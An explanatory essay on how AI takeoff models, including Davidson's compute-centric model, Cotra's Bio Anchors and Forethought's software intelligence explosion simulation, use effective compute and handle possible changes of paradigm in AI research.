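# How AI takeoff models represent changes of paradigm

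## Takeoff models, effective compute and what counts as a change of paradigm

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being very useful economically to matching and then surpassing people at nearly all cognitive work. A takeoff model is a set of equations for estimating how long that period lasts and how much AI improves during it. Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning, in which a training program adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network performs well on a large set of examples. Takeoff models developed alongside deep learning, and most of them convert every advance in AI research into an equivalent amount of extra computing power. This conversion is convenient, but it is less clear that it would still work if researchers replaced deep learning, or rebuilt it so thoroughly that past trends stopped applying.

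### What goes in and what comes out

Most of the inputs are economic quantities: how much developers spend on chips, how much computation a dollar buys, how many researchers work on better methods, and how much computing power those researchers have for experiments. The modeller also adds some parameters that nobody can observe directly, such as how quickly good ideas run out.

Takeoff models output the dates at which AI passes chosen milestones, or the intervals between those dates. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) instead uses a series of milestones. An early one is an "Automated Coder", which could replace the entire coding staff of an AI project. A later one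 is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which would make the project's human researchers obsolete. The last is superintelligence, defined as AI whose lead over the best people, in nearly every kind of cognitive work, is twice their lead over the median professional.

A takeoff model links inputs to milestones through a loop, which a computer runs in small time steps. At each step, the program calculates how capable the best AI is, how much AI research it could do, how fast methods improve with that help, and therefore how capable AI will be at the next step. The loop needs a common unit to combine different sources of progress. A year of researchers' work, cleaner training data and more chips all raise capability, but the program cannot add them up until someone decides how much of one is equivalent to a given amount of another.

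Modellers have settled on compute, the number of arithmetical operations a computer performs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The research organisation Epoch AI defends this choice in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, arguing that the other two main inputs to deep learning, data and algorithms, tend to follow compute. Training compute is proportional to the size of a network times the amount of data it trains on. The best results come from growing size and data at about the same rate, so the need for data grows only about half as fast as the need for compute. Developers can also use compute to generate artificial data. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that many algorithmic ideas may only work, or only become testable, once hardware is fast enough. These arguments are based on how deep learning behaves, and they might not hold for a successor that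 needed little training data or depended on some other scarce input.

### Effective compute

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Effective compute records the saving as if it were extra hardware:

effective compute = software × physical compute

In Davidson's example, one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software. Suppose a developer trained a system with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020, and in 2025 has ten times as much physical compute as well as the better software. The new run uses 10²⁵ FLOP, but it counts as 10²⁶ in 2020 units. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, or OOM, so the developer has gained two OOMs of effective compute, one from chips and one from software. Because effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates, just as its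 OOMs are the sum of theirs, which makes growth models much simpler to build.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses "software" to mean every source of AI progress other than more compute. This includes algorithms, data, fine-tuning (extra training for particular uses), the tools that surround a model, and techniques that let a model reason for longer before answering.

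Effective compute is a fairly recent measure. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* recounts, earlier forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil compared computers with the brain by raw operations per second. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report added an estimate of future algorithmic progress and converted it into equivalent increases in training compute. Davidson and others kept this unit and added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

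For a single innovation, the corresponding measure is the compute multiplier, or compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an older method would need to match a newer one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to all existing methods together and defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability. One simple yardstick it uses is the prediction accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. By the paper's count, the cost of training a model to that level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

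Researchers infer software progress from whatever improvement is left over after they have accounted for compute. Cunningham and colleagues liken it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot attribute to more labour or capital. A better training method, a better data set and a wholly new kind of AI would all count as software progress, and the equation would still hold. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think the equation has the wrong form, because past improvements appear to have helped large training runs more than small ones.

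### Scaling laws

A compute multiplier makes sense only against some curve that links compute to performance. Such a curve, fitted to the results of actual training runs, is a scaling law. For language models the usual measure of performance is the loss, a score for errors in predicting text, where lower is better. Part of the loss never goes away, because text is not fully predictable. The rest tends to shrink as a power of the compute C:

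loss = floor + a × C^(−α)

The scaling exponent α determines how fast performance improves as compute grows. To use invented values, each extra OOM of compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11% if α = 0.05 and by about 21% if α = 0.10. After six OOMs, half of the reducible loss remains with the smaller exponent and a quarter with the larger one.

Modellers often treat broader measures of ability as a linear function of the logarithm of compute: capability = k × log(compute) + b, where k is the slope and b is the intercept. Percentage scores on a test fit this formula poorly because they cannot exceed 100. Scales with no upper limit fit better, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and the "time horizon" used by the evaluation group METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete.

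### Three kinds of change

The word "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn. His *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) described scientists working for long periods within a shared body of exemplary achievements, methods and standards, and occasionally abandoning it for another. Kuhn called rival paradigms incommensurable, a term from geometry for lengths with no common measure. AI modellers use "paradigm" far more loosely.

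People use the term "paradigm change" loosely, as descriptions of the reasoning models that arrived in 2024 show. Developers made these models by taking ordinary language models and adding a second stage of training by trial and reward, on which they at first spent little. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls their arrival "shifting the paradigm". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists them as software progress, alongside the earlier switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Both descriptions are reasonable. If paradigm change means a change in the basic design or training method of AI systems, rather than an improvement within the existing one, people will still disagree about particular cases. For a takeoff model,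 the label matters less than what happens to the curve, and there are three possibilities.

A level shift multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. In the straight-line picture, b rises and k stays the same. Amodei supposes that a $1 million model solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. An innovation with a compute multiplier of two then lowers the cost of the 40% model to $5 million and the cost of the 60% model to $50 million.

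A slope shift changes the scaling exponent, or k, so the gain depends on how much compute the developer has. Suppose a new design does no better than the old one at $1 million but gains 30 points instead of 20 with each tenfold increase in spending. The table shows both cases, calculated from Amodei's figures, with the compute multiplier in brackets.

| Training budget | Old design | After a level shift | After a slope shift |
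|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | 26% (2×) | 20% (1×) |
| $10 million | 40% | 46% (2×) | 50% (3.2×) |
| $100 million | 60% | 66% (2×) | 80% (10×) |

A researcher who tried the slope-shifting design only on a $1 million budget would conclude that it was worthless. Epoch AI suggests that two real methods, training on human feedback and training for reasoning, would plausibly have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2 but probably became very important at the size of GPT-4. To allow for such cases, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) rather than a single number. The new method matches the old method's performance at compute C while using only C/f(C). A level shift is the special case in which f is constant. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) takes that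 case as its working assumption, with all progress raising b, but acknowledges that some progress may have changed k.

The remaining possibility is a new-capability shift, which allows something that the old design could not do with any amount of compute. For example, a program that predicts each word of a text from the four words before it cannot use a name from the previous page. A design with a longer memory can, and no amount of extra compute would let the four-word program catch up. According to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Cotra's report allowed for this possibility, since its distribution for the compute needed to reach human-level AI with 2020 methods could place some probability on "no amount would be enough".

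In practice, a slope shift can be hard to tell from a new-capability shift. An old design that needs 10¹⁵ times more compute than the world has is as useless as one that cannot do the task at all, and a very shallow slope looks much like a plateau when there are only a handful of experiments. The two shifts are very different in the equations, because the compute the old design would need is large but finite for a slope shift, while no amount would be enough for a new-capability shift.

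Efficiency can also rise without raising the highest capability developers can achieve. Developers often use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, to match a level the large model has already reached with less compute. Epoch AI points out that if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation does not give a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP a more capable model than before. Applying an efficiency multiplier measured below the frontier would wrongly predict that it does.

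### Changes that the curve does not show

A new paradigm could alter a takeoff without changing today's capabilities, by changing other parameters of the model. One is the returns to software research, r, which summarises how hard it is to find further improvements. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does the research and r is above 1, progress accelerates because each improvement speeds up the research that follows. A new design might raise r because its easy improvements have not yet been found. Amodei describes the early days of reasoning models this way, with huge gains available from spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on the new training stage. A new design might also lower r, if it required large experiments that no number of clever researchers could replace.

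Another parameter is the effective limit, the ceiling a modeller sets on how efficient AI software can become. A different design could have a higher ceiling than deep learning, or a lower one that it reached sooner. Forethought's model includes both r and a ceiling, but Forethought acknowledges that the model doesn't cover a radical paradigm shift or the possibility that the current paradigm soon stops yielding progress.

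### What a multiplier can express

The central question is which of the three shifts a compute multiplier can express. It can express a level shift, which is itself a multiplier. The other two came up in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of a paper. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* says that a paradigm shift might bring massive progress without much increase in effective compute. A reader objected that this is impossible by definition, because effective compute is the amount of compute the old paradigm would need for the same performance, so it rises whenever capabilities do. The reader added that the paper might mean the old paradigm would need infinite compute.

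The reply instead described a steep slope shift. Suppose each doubling of compute in a new paradigm improves capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. A tenfold efficiency gain within that paradigm equals a little over three doublings, so it is worth about ten OOMs of effective compute on the old curve. The same progress is one OOM when measured in the new paradigm's compute and ten when measured in the old one's, and a modeller who uses a single multiplier has to choose between them.

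## The compute-centric model and its assumption about the current paradigm

The best-known takeoff model is Tom Davidson's from 2023, which extends a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked the simpler question of when AI would transform the economy, and began by estimating how much compute would have been enough to build such an AI with 2020 methods. Davidson used his model to estimate how long the takeoff would last. Both treat a better algorithm as equivalent to cheaper compute, so Davidson's model inherits many of Cotra's assumptions about future methods, as he acknowledged.

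### Bio Anchors

Cotra's report, which most people call Bio Anchors, starts from the question of how much compute experts would have needed to train a transformative system if AI methods had stopped improving in 2020. In this hypothetical, the experts receive a vast amount of computing power and, in Davidson's version, have two to five years to experiment with it.

Nobody could measure this, so Cotra took her guesses from biology. One is the computation a human brain performs up to the age of about 32. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, calculates this as 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Another, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors*, is the computation it would take to train a neural network that does as much computation when running as the brain does. The highest guess is the total computation of all the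 nervous systems in evolutionary history. Cotra combined her guesses into a probability distribution with a median of about 10³⁵ FLOP, twelve OOMs more than it took to train GPT-3, the leading language model of the time.

Two trends then reduce the twelve OOMs. Training runs grow because chips get cheaper and developers spend more, and the requirement shrinks as algorithms improve. Cotra's best guess was that spending and the computation a dollar buys would each double every two and a half years, and that software efficiency would double every two to three. Effective compute would grow by 0.36 OOMs a year, slowing to 0.26 once a single training run cost 1% of US GDP. According to Davidson, Cotra's median date for human-level AI was 2053.

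Cotra did consider changes of paradigm, in a passage that Alexander reproduces in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). She distinguished incremental progress from "breakthrough" progress, which would make a system feasible that had been impossible or astronomically expensive to train. Her calculation represents incremental progress as a steady fall in the compute needed for training. It represents the need for a breakthrough mainly as the probability that no amount of compute would have been enough. Bio Anchors put a 10% probability on training taking more compute than evolution did, and Davidson cut this to 4% for his simulations. Such a probability covers the chance that AI needs a new paradigm, but it does not indicate when one would arrive or how it would behave.

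### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson named his version the Full Takeoff Model. He raised Cotra's median requirement tenfold, to 10³⁶ FLOP, because his target was harder to reach. That target was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. He weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020.

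Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of tasks, so the model also needs a compute requirement for that weaker AI. Davidson calls the ratio between the two requirements the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is 4 OOMs, and he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. GPT-3 used about 300 times more training compute than GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which makes it about 5 OOMs. Evidence from brain size suggests a smaller gap. People with 10% more brain volume score about 5 IQ points higher. If that relationship held over a tenfold increase, 2 OOMs might be enough, though Davidson admits this is a heroic extrapolation. The gap may also be smaller because it is hard to automate only part of a job, so AI that can take over a useful part may be nearly good enough to take over the whole.

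David Schneider-Joseph, who commented on the work in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, thinks some of this evidence is irrelevant because progress within a single skill, such as the board game Go, reveals little about the gap that matters, which is between the easiest and hardest economically useful tasks for an AI. He suspects the real gap is wider.

The model then uses effective compute to determine what share of tasks AI can perform. Under Davidson's best guesses, a training run of 10³² effective FLOP produces AI that can perform 20% of tasks, a run of 10³⁶ produces AI that can perform all of them, and the model interpolates between the two. Effective compute is the model's only measure of an AI system's quality, so two systems trained with 10³⁴ effective FLOP can perform the same tasks, even if one developer reached that level with a bigger data centre and the other with a new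 architecture.

What remains is how fast effective compute grows. Davidson splits it into three factors:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The model bases its estimates of software efficiency and FLOP per dollar on past research spending. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, and each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Spending starts growing faster when investors "wake up" to AI's potential, which the model assumes happens once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. For a few years, developers can also use a larger share of the world's chips for the largest training run. Effective compute therefore grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later, or roughly 0.5 on average.

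Without any help from AI, covering 4 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year takes 8 years. In the full model, AI that takes over a share x of research tasks frees people to concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI workers can also far outnumber human ones, which can raise the multiplier to as much as 1/(1 − x)³ under Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks. Beyond that, the tasks AI cannot do prevent further gains. Automating 20% of research tasks therefore makes research between 1.25 and about 2 times as fast, and automating half of them makes it between 2 and 8 times as fast. The same reasoning applies to the wider economy, whose growth pays for larger training runs.

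| Davidson's calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Gap divided by average speed, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model with more realistic bottlenecks, still no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model with AI automating research and other work | 5 |
| Median of the Monte Carlo simulation | 3 |

Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the model 10,000 times in a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the model's public website. The median is lower than Davidson's single best guess partly because he excluded combinations of inputs implying that AI could already automate a noticeable part of the economy, and those tended to have wide gaps. The middle 80% of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The results include only runs in which AI could automate everything by 2100, so the possibility that deep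 learning never makes this possible hardly affects them.

The compute requirement for AGI affects the length of takeoff more than any other input, and the size of the gap has the second-largest effect. When Davidson lowered the median requirement to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

### A hundredfold improvement in the simple sum

This arithmetic can easily represent a level shift. A design that made training 100 times more efficient at every scale would add 2 OOMs of effective compute, equal to four years of progress at 0.5 OOMs a year. The design's effect on the length of takeoff would depend on when researchers discovered it.

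| Effective compute when the improvement arrives | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| More than 2 OOMs below the 20% mark | 8 years, starting 4 years sooner |
| 1 OOM below the 20% mark | 6 years |
| 1 OOM above the 20% mark | 4 years |
| 3 OOMs above the 20% mark | 6 years |

In the first case, both milestones come sooner and the gap between them doesn't change. In the last case, half of the improvement takes AI past the 100% mark. That half doesn't shorten takeoff, but it does bring superintelligence closer.

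A new design could shorten the time needed to cross the gap by more than the average speed implies. Of Davidson's 4 OOMs, about one comes from the temporary surge in the share of chips, and the other three take seven or eight years of growth at 0.4 OOMs a year. If a new design supplies two of those three, the remaining one takes two and a half years. Davidson's estimate for a gap of only 2 OOMs is similar, at two to three years. In the full model the time could fall further, because more capable AI would immediately contribute to research.

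A modeller can represent a level shift in the Full Takeoff Model by multiplying the software term by 100 on a chosen date. Software efficiency in the model rises smoothly with research spending, so the modeller has to impose this jump or any other departure from that pattern.

### What Davidson assumes

In his summary, Davidson says that developers in his framework reach AGI by improving and scaling up current approaches, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms". He lists as limitations the model's assumptions that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI in 2020, that better algorithms only reduce that amount, and that capabilities improve continuously as research effort accumulates. The model also leaves out data and training environments, although a successor to deep learning might need much more or much less of them.

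In the open questions near the end of *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that the first algorithm to achieve a new capability often uses orders of magnitude less compute than any earlier algorithm would have needed. He calls this "at odds with our formalism", in which the compute required for every capability, old or new, halves about every two years. He adds that a better framework might imply that 10³⁶ FLOP, the number on which the rest of the model depends most, would not have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms.

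One of Davidson's examples compares two chess programs, Fritz from 1998 and Stockfish from 2021, each running on various amounts of compute. Stockfish could match Fritz's play with about 100 times less compute at the older program's hardware level, and with about 500 times less on hardware 100 times faster. For Fritz to match Stockfish's best play, he estimates, it would have needed more than 10 OOMs of extra compute, rather than the 2 or 3 that separate the programs when the target is Fritz's best play. That estimate requires extending Fritz's curve far beyond any real computer, and chess is a narrow test. Still, researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute new methods need to reproduce an old result, whereas takeoff depends on results that nobody has achieved yet.

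Schneider-Joseph raised a similar concern using scaling laws. In the experiments he cites, which trained models on recorded speech, the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew as roughly the 0.18 power of compute. If that trend held from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, a modeller who measured the advantage at 10²⁴ and treated it as constant would underestimate it at 10³⁶ by a factor of about 150. This slope shift happened within deep learning, so a software term that multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale can be wrong by two OOMs even without a change as drastic as abandoning neural networks.

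### Jumps that Davidson added by hand

Davidson accounted for jumps by adjusting the simulation results by eye. He gave a probability of about 6% to a "substantial" discontinuity around the human range of ability, meaning a single jump worth more than ten years of progress at earlier rates. His post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a probability of about 15% that takeoff lasts less than a year if progress stays continuous, and about 25% overall. He added the extra 10 or so percentage points mostly because of possible jumps.

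The two adjustments do not quite match. A 6% chance of a jump can add at most 6 percentage points, and closer to 5 after excluding the cases where takeoff would have been that short anyway. The rest presumably comes from smaller jumps. At 0.5 OOMs a year, ten years of progress is 5 OOMs, a 100,000-fold improvement that would cross the whole best-guess gap at once. The hundredfold improvement above equals only four years of progress, so it would not count as substantial by Davidson's definition, but it could halve the length of takeoff. The 6% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of a new paradigm, because it leaves out changes large enough to matter a great deal.

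Davidson adjusted only for paradigm changes that speed things up. But in his strongest case for a slow takeoff, he lists the need for new algorithmic paradigms among the bottlenecks that the model leaves out. If deep learning carried AI past the 20% mark and then stalled, takeoff would last until researchers found a successor, which might take one year or thirty years. He lengthened takeoff by about 30% overall, but only to account for delays in putting AI to work, moving staff to new tasks and collecting data.

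He also considered treating a sudden leap as evidence for an extremely narrow gap, in which a little more compute takes AI from performing a fifth of all tasks to performing all of them. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander doubts that this is the right way to represent a leap. A new paradigm might give better results with less compute, and a clever enough person might think of it today, whatever the size of the largest training run. Alexander seems right, because a narrow gap ties the leap to a particular level of effective compute, and only some ideas have to wait for faster hardware. He concludes that Davidson has modelled how the current paradigm will proceed, and that readers who expect something else will not like the model.

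### Does the model depend on the current paradigm?

Some critics object that the model is worthless unless scaling up the current paradigm leads to AGI. Its defenders reply that it assumes much less. They say Davidson uses the history of deep learning to choose plausible parameter values and assumes that compute is an important driver of progress, neither of which commits him to the view that bigger language models will be enough for AGI.

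This dispute is partly about what "paradigm" means. If "the current paradigm" means enlarging language models that learn by predicting text, the defenders are right. The software term allows for new kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and very different architectures, as long as their combined gains roughly follow the long-run trend. But even the defenders accept that the model assumes AGI will not need a large, discontinuous breakthrough. If a change of paradigm means a change in the basic design or training method, Davidson's own description of the framework excludes it.

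A more philosophical defence is that some amount of compute must be enough. With unlimited compute, researchers could use 2020 methods to simulate evolution, or search through every possible program, until they found a general intelligence. That may well be true, and it makes Cotra's starting assumption very hard to refute. But it does little to support the forecast, which depends on placing the sufficient amount around 10³⁶ FLOP and the 20% mark around 10³². If the only route to AGI with 2020 methods were a brute-force search requiring an astronomical amount of compute, researchers would almost certainly find a better idea long before anyone could run the search, and the date of AGI would depend on when they had that idea.

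The defenders are therefore right that the model can represent a new design as extra effective compute, provided the old design could have matched it with a finite amount. But the critics are right about the model's numbers. The gap, the pace of software progress and the smooth link between compute and tasks are all based on experience with deep learning and comparisons with brains, and there is no particular reason to expect a successor to deep learning to share them. The model also has no variable for the time researchers might spend looking for a successor.

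Epoch AI's later model, GATE (2025), makes the same assumption. It combines a compute-based account of AI development with a model of automation and economic growth, and the share of tasks that AI can automate again depends on effective compute. GATE models investment in a more sophisticated way, since spending on AI responds to the returns investors expect, whereas Davidson specified the spending path himself.

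### How the 2023 forecasts have fared

Davidson's dates are now of historical interest. His simulations gave 2043 as the median year in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks, and he expected investors to recognize AI's potential in about 2034. Alexander already thought 2034 was far too late when he reviewed the model in 2023.

In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander compares the forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computation but far off on algorithms, whose efficiency roughly tripled each year when they had expected gains of around 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image-recognition systems and lowered its estimate, though she warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*,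 which puts newer data into Davidson's model, reports an even wider gap, with growth of about 12-fold a year against an expected 2.5-fold. According to Alexander, the model gives a date of 2030 for AGI with the corrected figures.

The simple calculation also changes, because growth of 10.7-fold a year is about one OOM a year. At that rate, a gap of 4 OOMs takes four years to cross even if AI does none of the research. A hundredfold improvement equals two years of progress, instead of four at half an OOM a year, so a single innovation stands out less from the trend.

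Alexander concludes that the structure of Cotra's model held up and that most of the error came from one badly estimated input. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had objected that some change of paradigm would make her calculation irrelevant, but in Alexander's view no such change had occurred by 2026. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, maintains that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method still stands, because estimating how much compute AGI requires was the hard part and Cotra got it seriously wrong. The growth figures cannot settle this disagreement, because they measure how fast developers are moving along the scale but not where on it AGI lies. Software progress is also calculated as whatever improvement remains after accounting for compute, so a fairly radical new method would have appeared in the figures as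 a higher growth rate too.

Reasoning models were the closest thing to a test of this point. In his review, Schneider-Joseph wrote that he would not be shocked if some new trick, perhaps a better way of getting models to write out their intermediate steps, carried AI "over the finish line" within a few years. He doubted that the usual measures of algorithmic efficiency could capture such an advance. The Full Takeoff Model could represent part of it through an optional setting, off by default, that lets developers make up for a smaller training run by giving the AI longer to think. Davidson thought this might lower the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, the length of the tasks AI could complete began to rise faster. Alexander counts this as one of only two kinks in the history of AI progress, but considers it too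 small to be the upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind.

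## Models of AI improving AI software

In the Full Takeoff Model, better software is only one of the things that raise effective compute. A newer group of models holds hardware fixed to isolate the software feedback loop, in which better AI does more AI research and so produces better AI. One reason for this focus, given by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, is that a company can put improved AI to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. Most of these models borrow their central equation from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies.

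### Jones's equation

Earlier growth theories implied that economies should grow faster and faster as they employ more researchers, which had not happened. Jones's equation allows for research getting harder. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it like this:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI software. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their individual productivity. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only about 52%. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out".

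Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β = 0.25 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by about 16% every time software doubles. Economists call such a model semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces growth, but steady growth requires more and more researchers. For the growth rate to hold steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so software doubles λ/β times each time the number of researchers doubles. This ratio is r, the returns to software research.

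### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of compute, C. If better software halves the computation each AI researcher needs, the company can run twice as many of them. Labour is therefore proportional to software, L = C × A, and the growth rate becomes:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software now has two opposite effects on its growth rate. The larger AI workforce multiplies the rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β (that is, r is above 1), the growth rate rises with every doubling. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, software keeps improving but more and more slowly. Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is also above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

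When r is above 1, the equation implies that the level of software becomes infinite by a definite date. Nobody expects this, so modellers usually add a ceiling. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" because A measures how efficiently AI can do a given amount of work. He thinks economists still need to model an explosion of intelligence.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They concentrated on estimating r and argued that it could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI had automated AI research. In a sequel published by Forethought later that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden examined how fast and how far this progress would go.

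### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, and the company's compute stays constant from then on. Since researchers also need compute to test their ideas, Davidson and Houlden replace L in Jones's equation with a combination of the two:

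research effort = labour^α × experimental compute^(1−α)

The median assumptions are α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6. Their product is p = 0.3, so doubling the number of AI researchers working in parallel raises the pace of progress by about 23%. In this version r equals p/β, so with β = 0.25 it is 1.2.

The 900-fold increase in labour makes software progress only about 15 times faster. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast helps more, multiplying it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Five AI researchers' direct estimates for the same scenario imply a speed-up of about 10 times, while their separate estimates of each source of the gain imply about 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easier improvements.

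| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The program then moves forward one doubling of software at a time, using a simple rule:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

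Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. Dividing by the median speed-up of 8 gives a first doubling time of about 11 days. With r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, the multiplier is 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so the next doubling takes about 3% less time. The program lowers r by a fixed amount after every doubling, so r reaches zero at the ceiling. The table applies the rule with every input at its median, which puts the ceiling 88 doublings away.

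| Doublings completed | Days elapsed | r | Days for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 53 | 1.13 | 9.8 |
| 15 | 144 | 1.00 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 233 | 0.86 | 10.0 |
| 35 | 356 | 0.72 | 17.0 |

The feedback loop raises the pace by only about a third before progress starts to slow, so most of the speed in this run comes from the initial eightfold jump. The loop matters more when r is higher. With r = 2.4, the second doubling is 11% quicker than the first. The median run fits about 35 doublings into a year, doublings that would have taken almost nine years at the earlier pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so these doublings count as a little over four years of overall progress.

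Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of overall AI progress happen within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress do. Within four months, at least three years of progress happen in about 40% of the runs and at least ten years in about 10%. Three years of progress at recent rates is roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, and GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT were three years apart. If AI takes over research gradually before the simulation's starting point, the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

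### Estimating r

In principle, measuring r only requires dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. But Davidson and Houlden had just one good measurement, from image-recognition systems, and they had to make five adjustments to it.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Growth in training efficiency divided by growth in the number of researchers | 1.4 |
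| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which new methods might work | 1.7 |
| Further improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments affect the estimate more than the measurement does. The doubling in the second row depends on how many extra copies of an AI researcher would be as useful as a single, more capable one. Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2, which lies between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity.

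The fifth row is the most relevant to new designs. As hardware grew, researchers could look for methods that work only at the new scale, so part of the measured progress may have come from the hardware. To correct for this, Davidson and Houlden use an OpenAI estimate that tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. By that measure, efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every 9, so they multiply r by 9/16.

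*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, but only the estimate for language models has a 90% interval entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from another. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, an idea that owes much to computer vision. Cunningham and colleagues use broader and rougher figures. They take both software efficiency and research inputs to have tripled each year, which makes r about 1.

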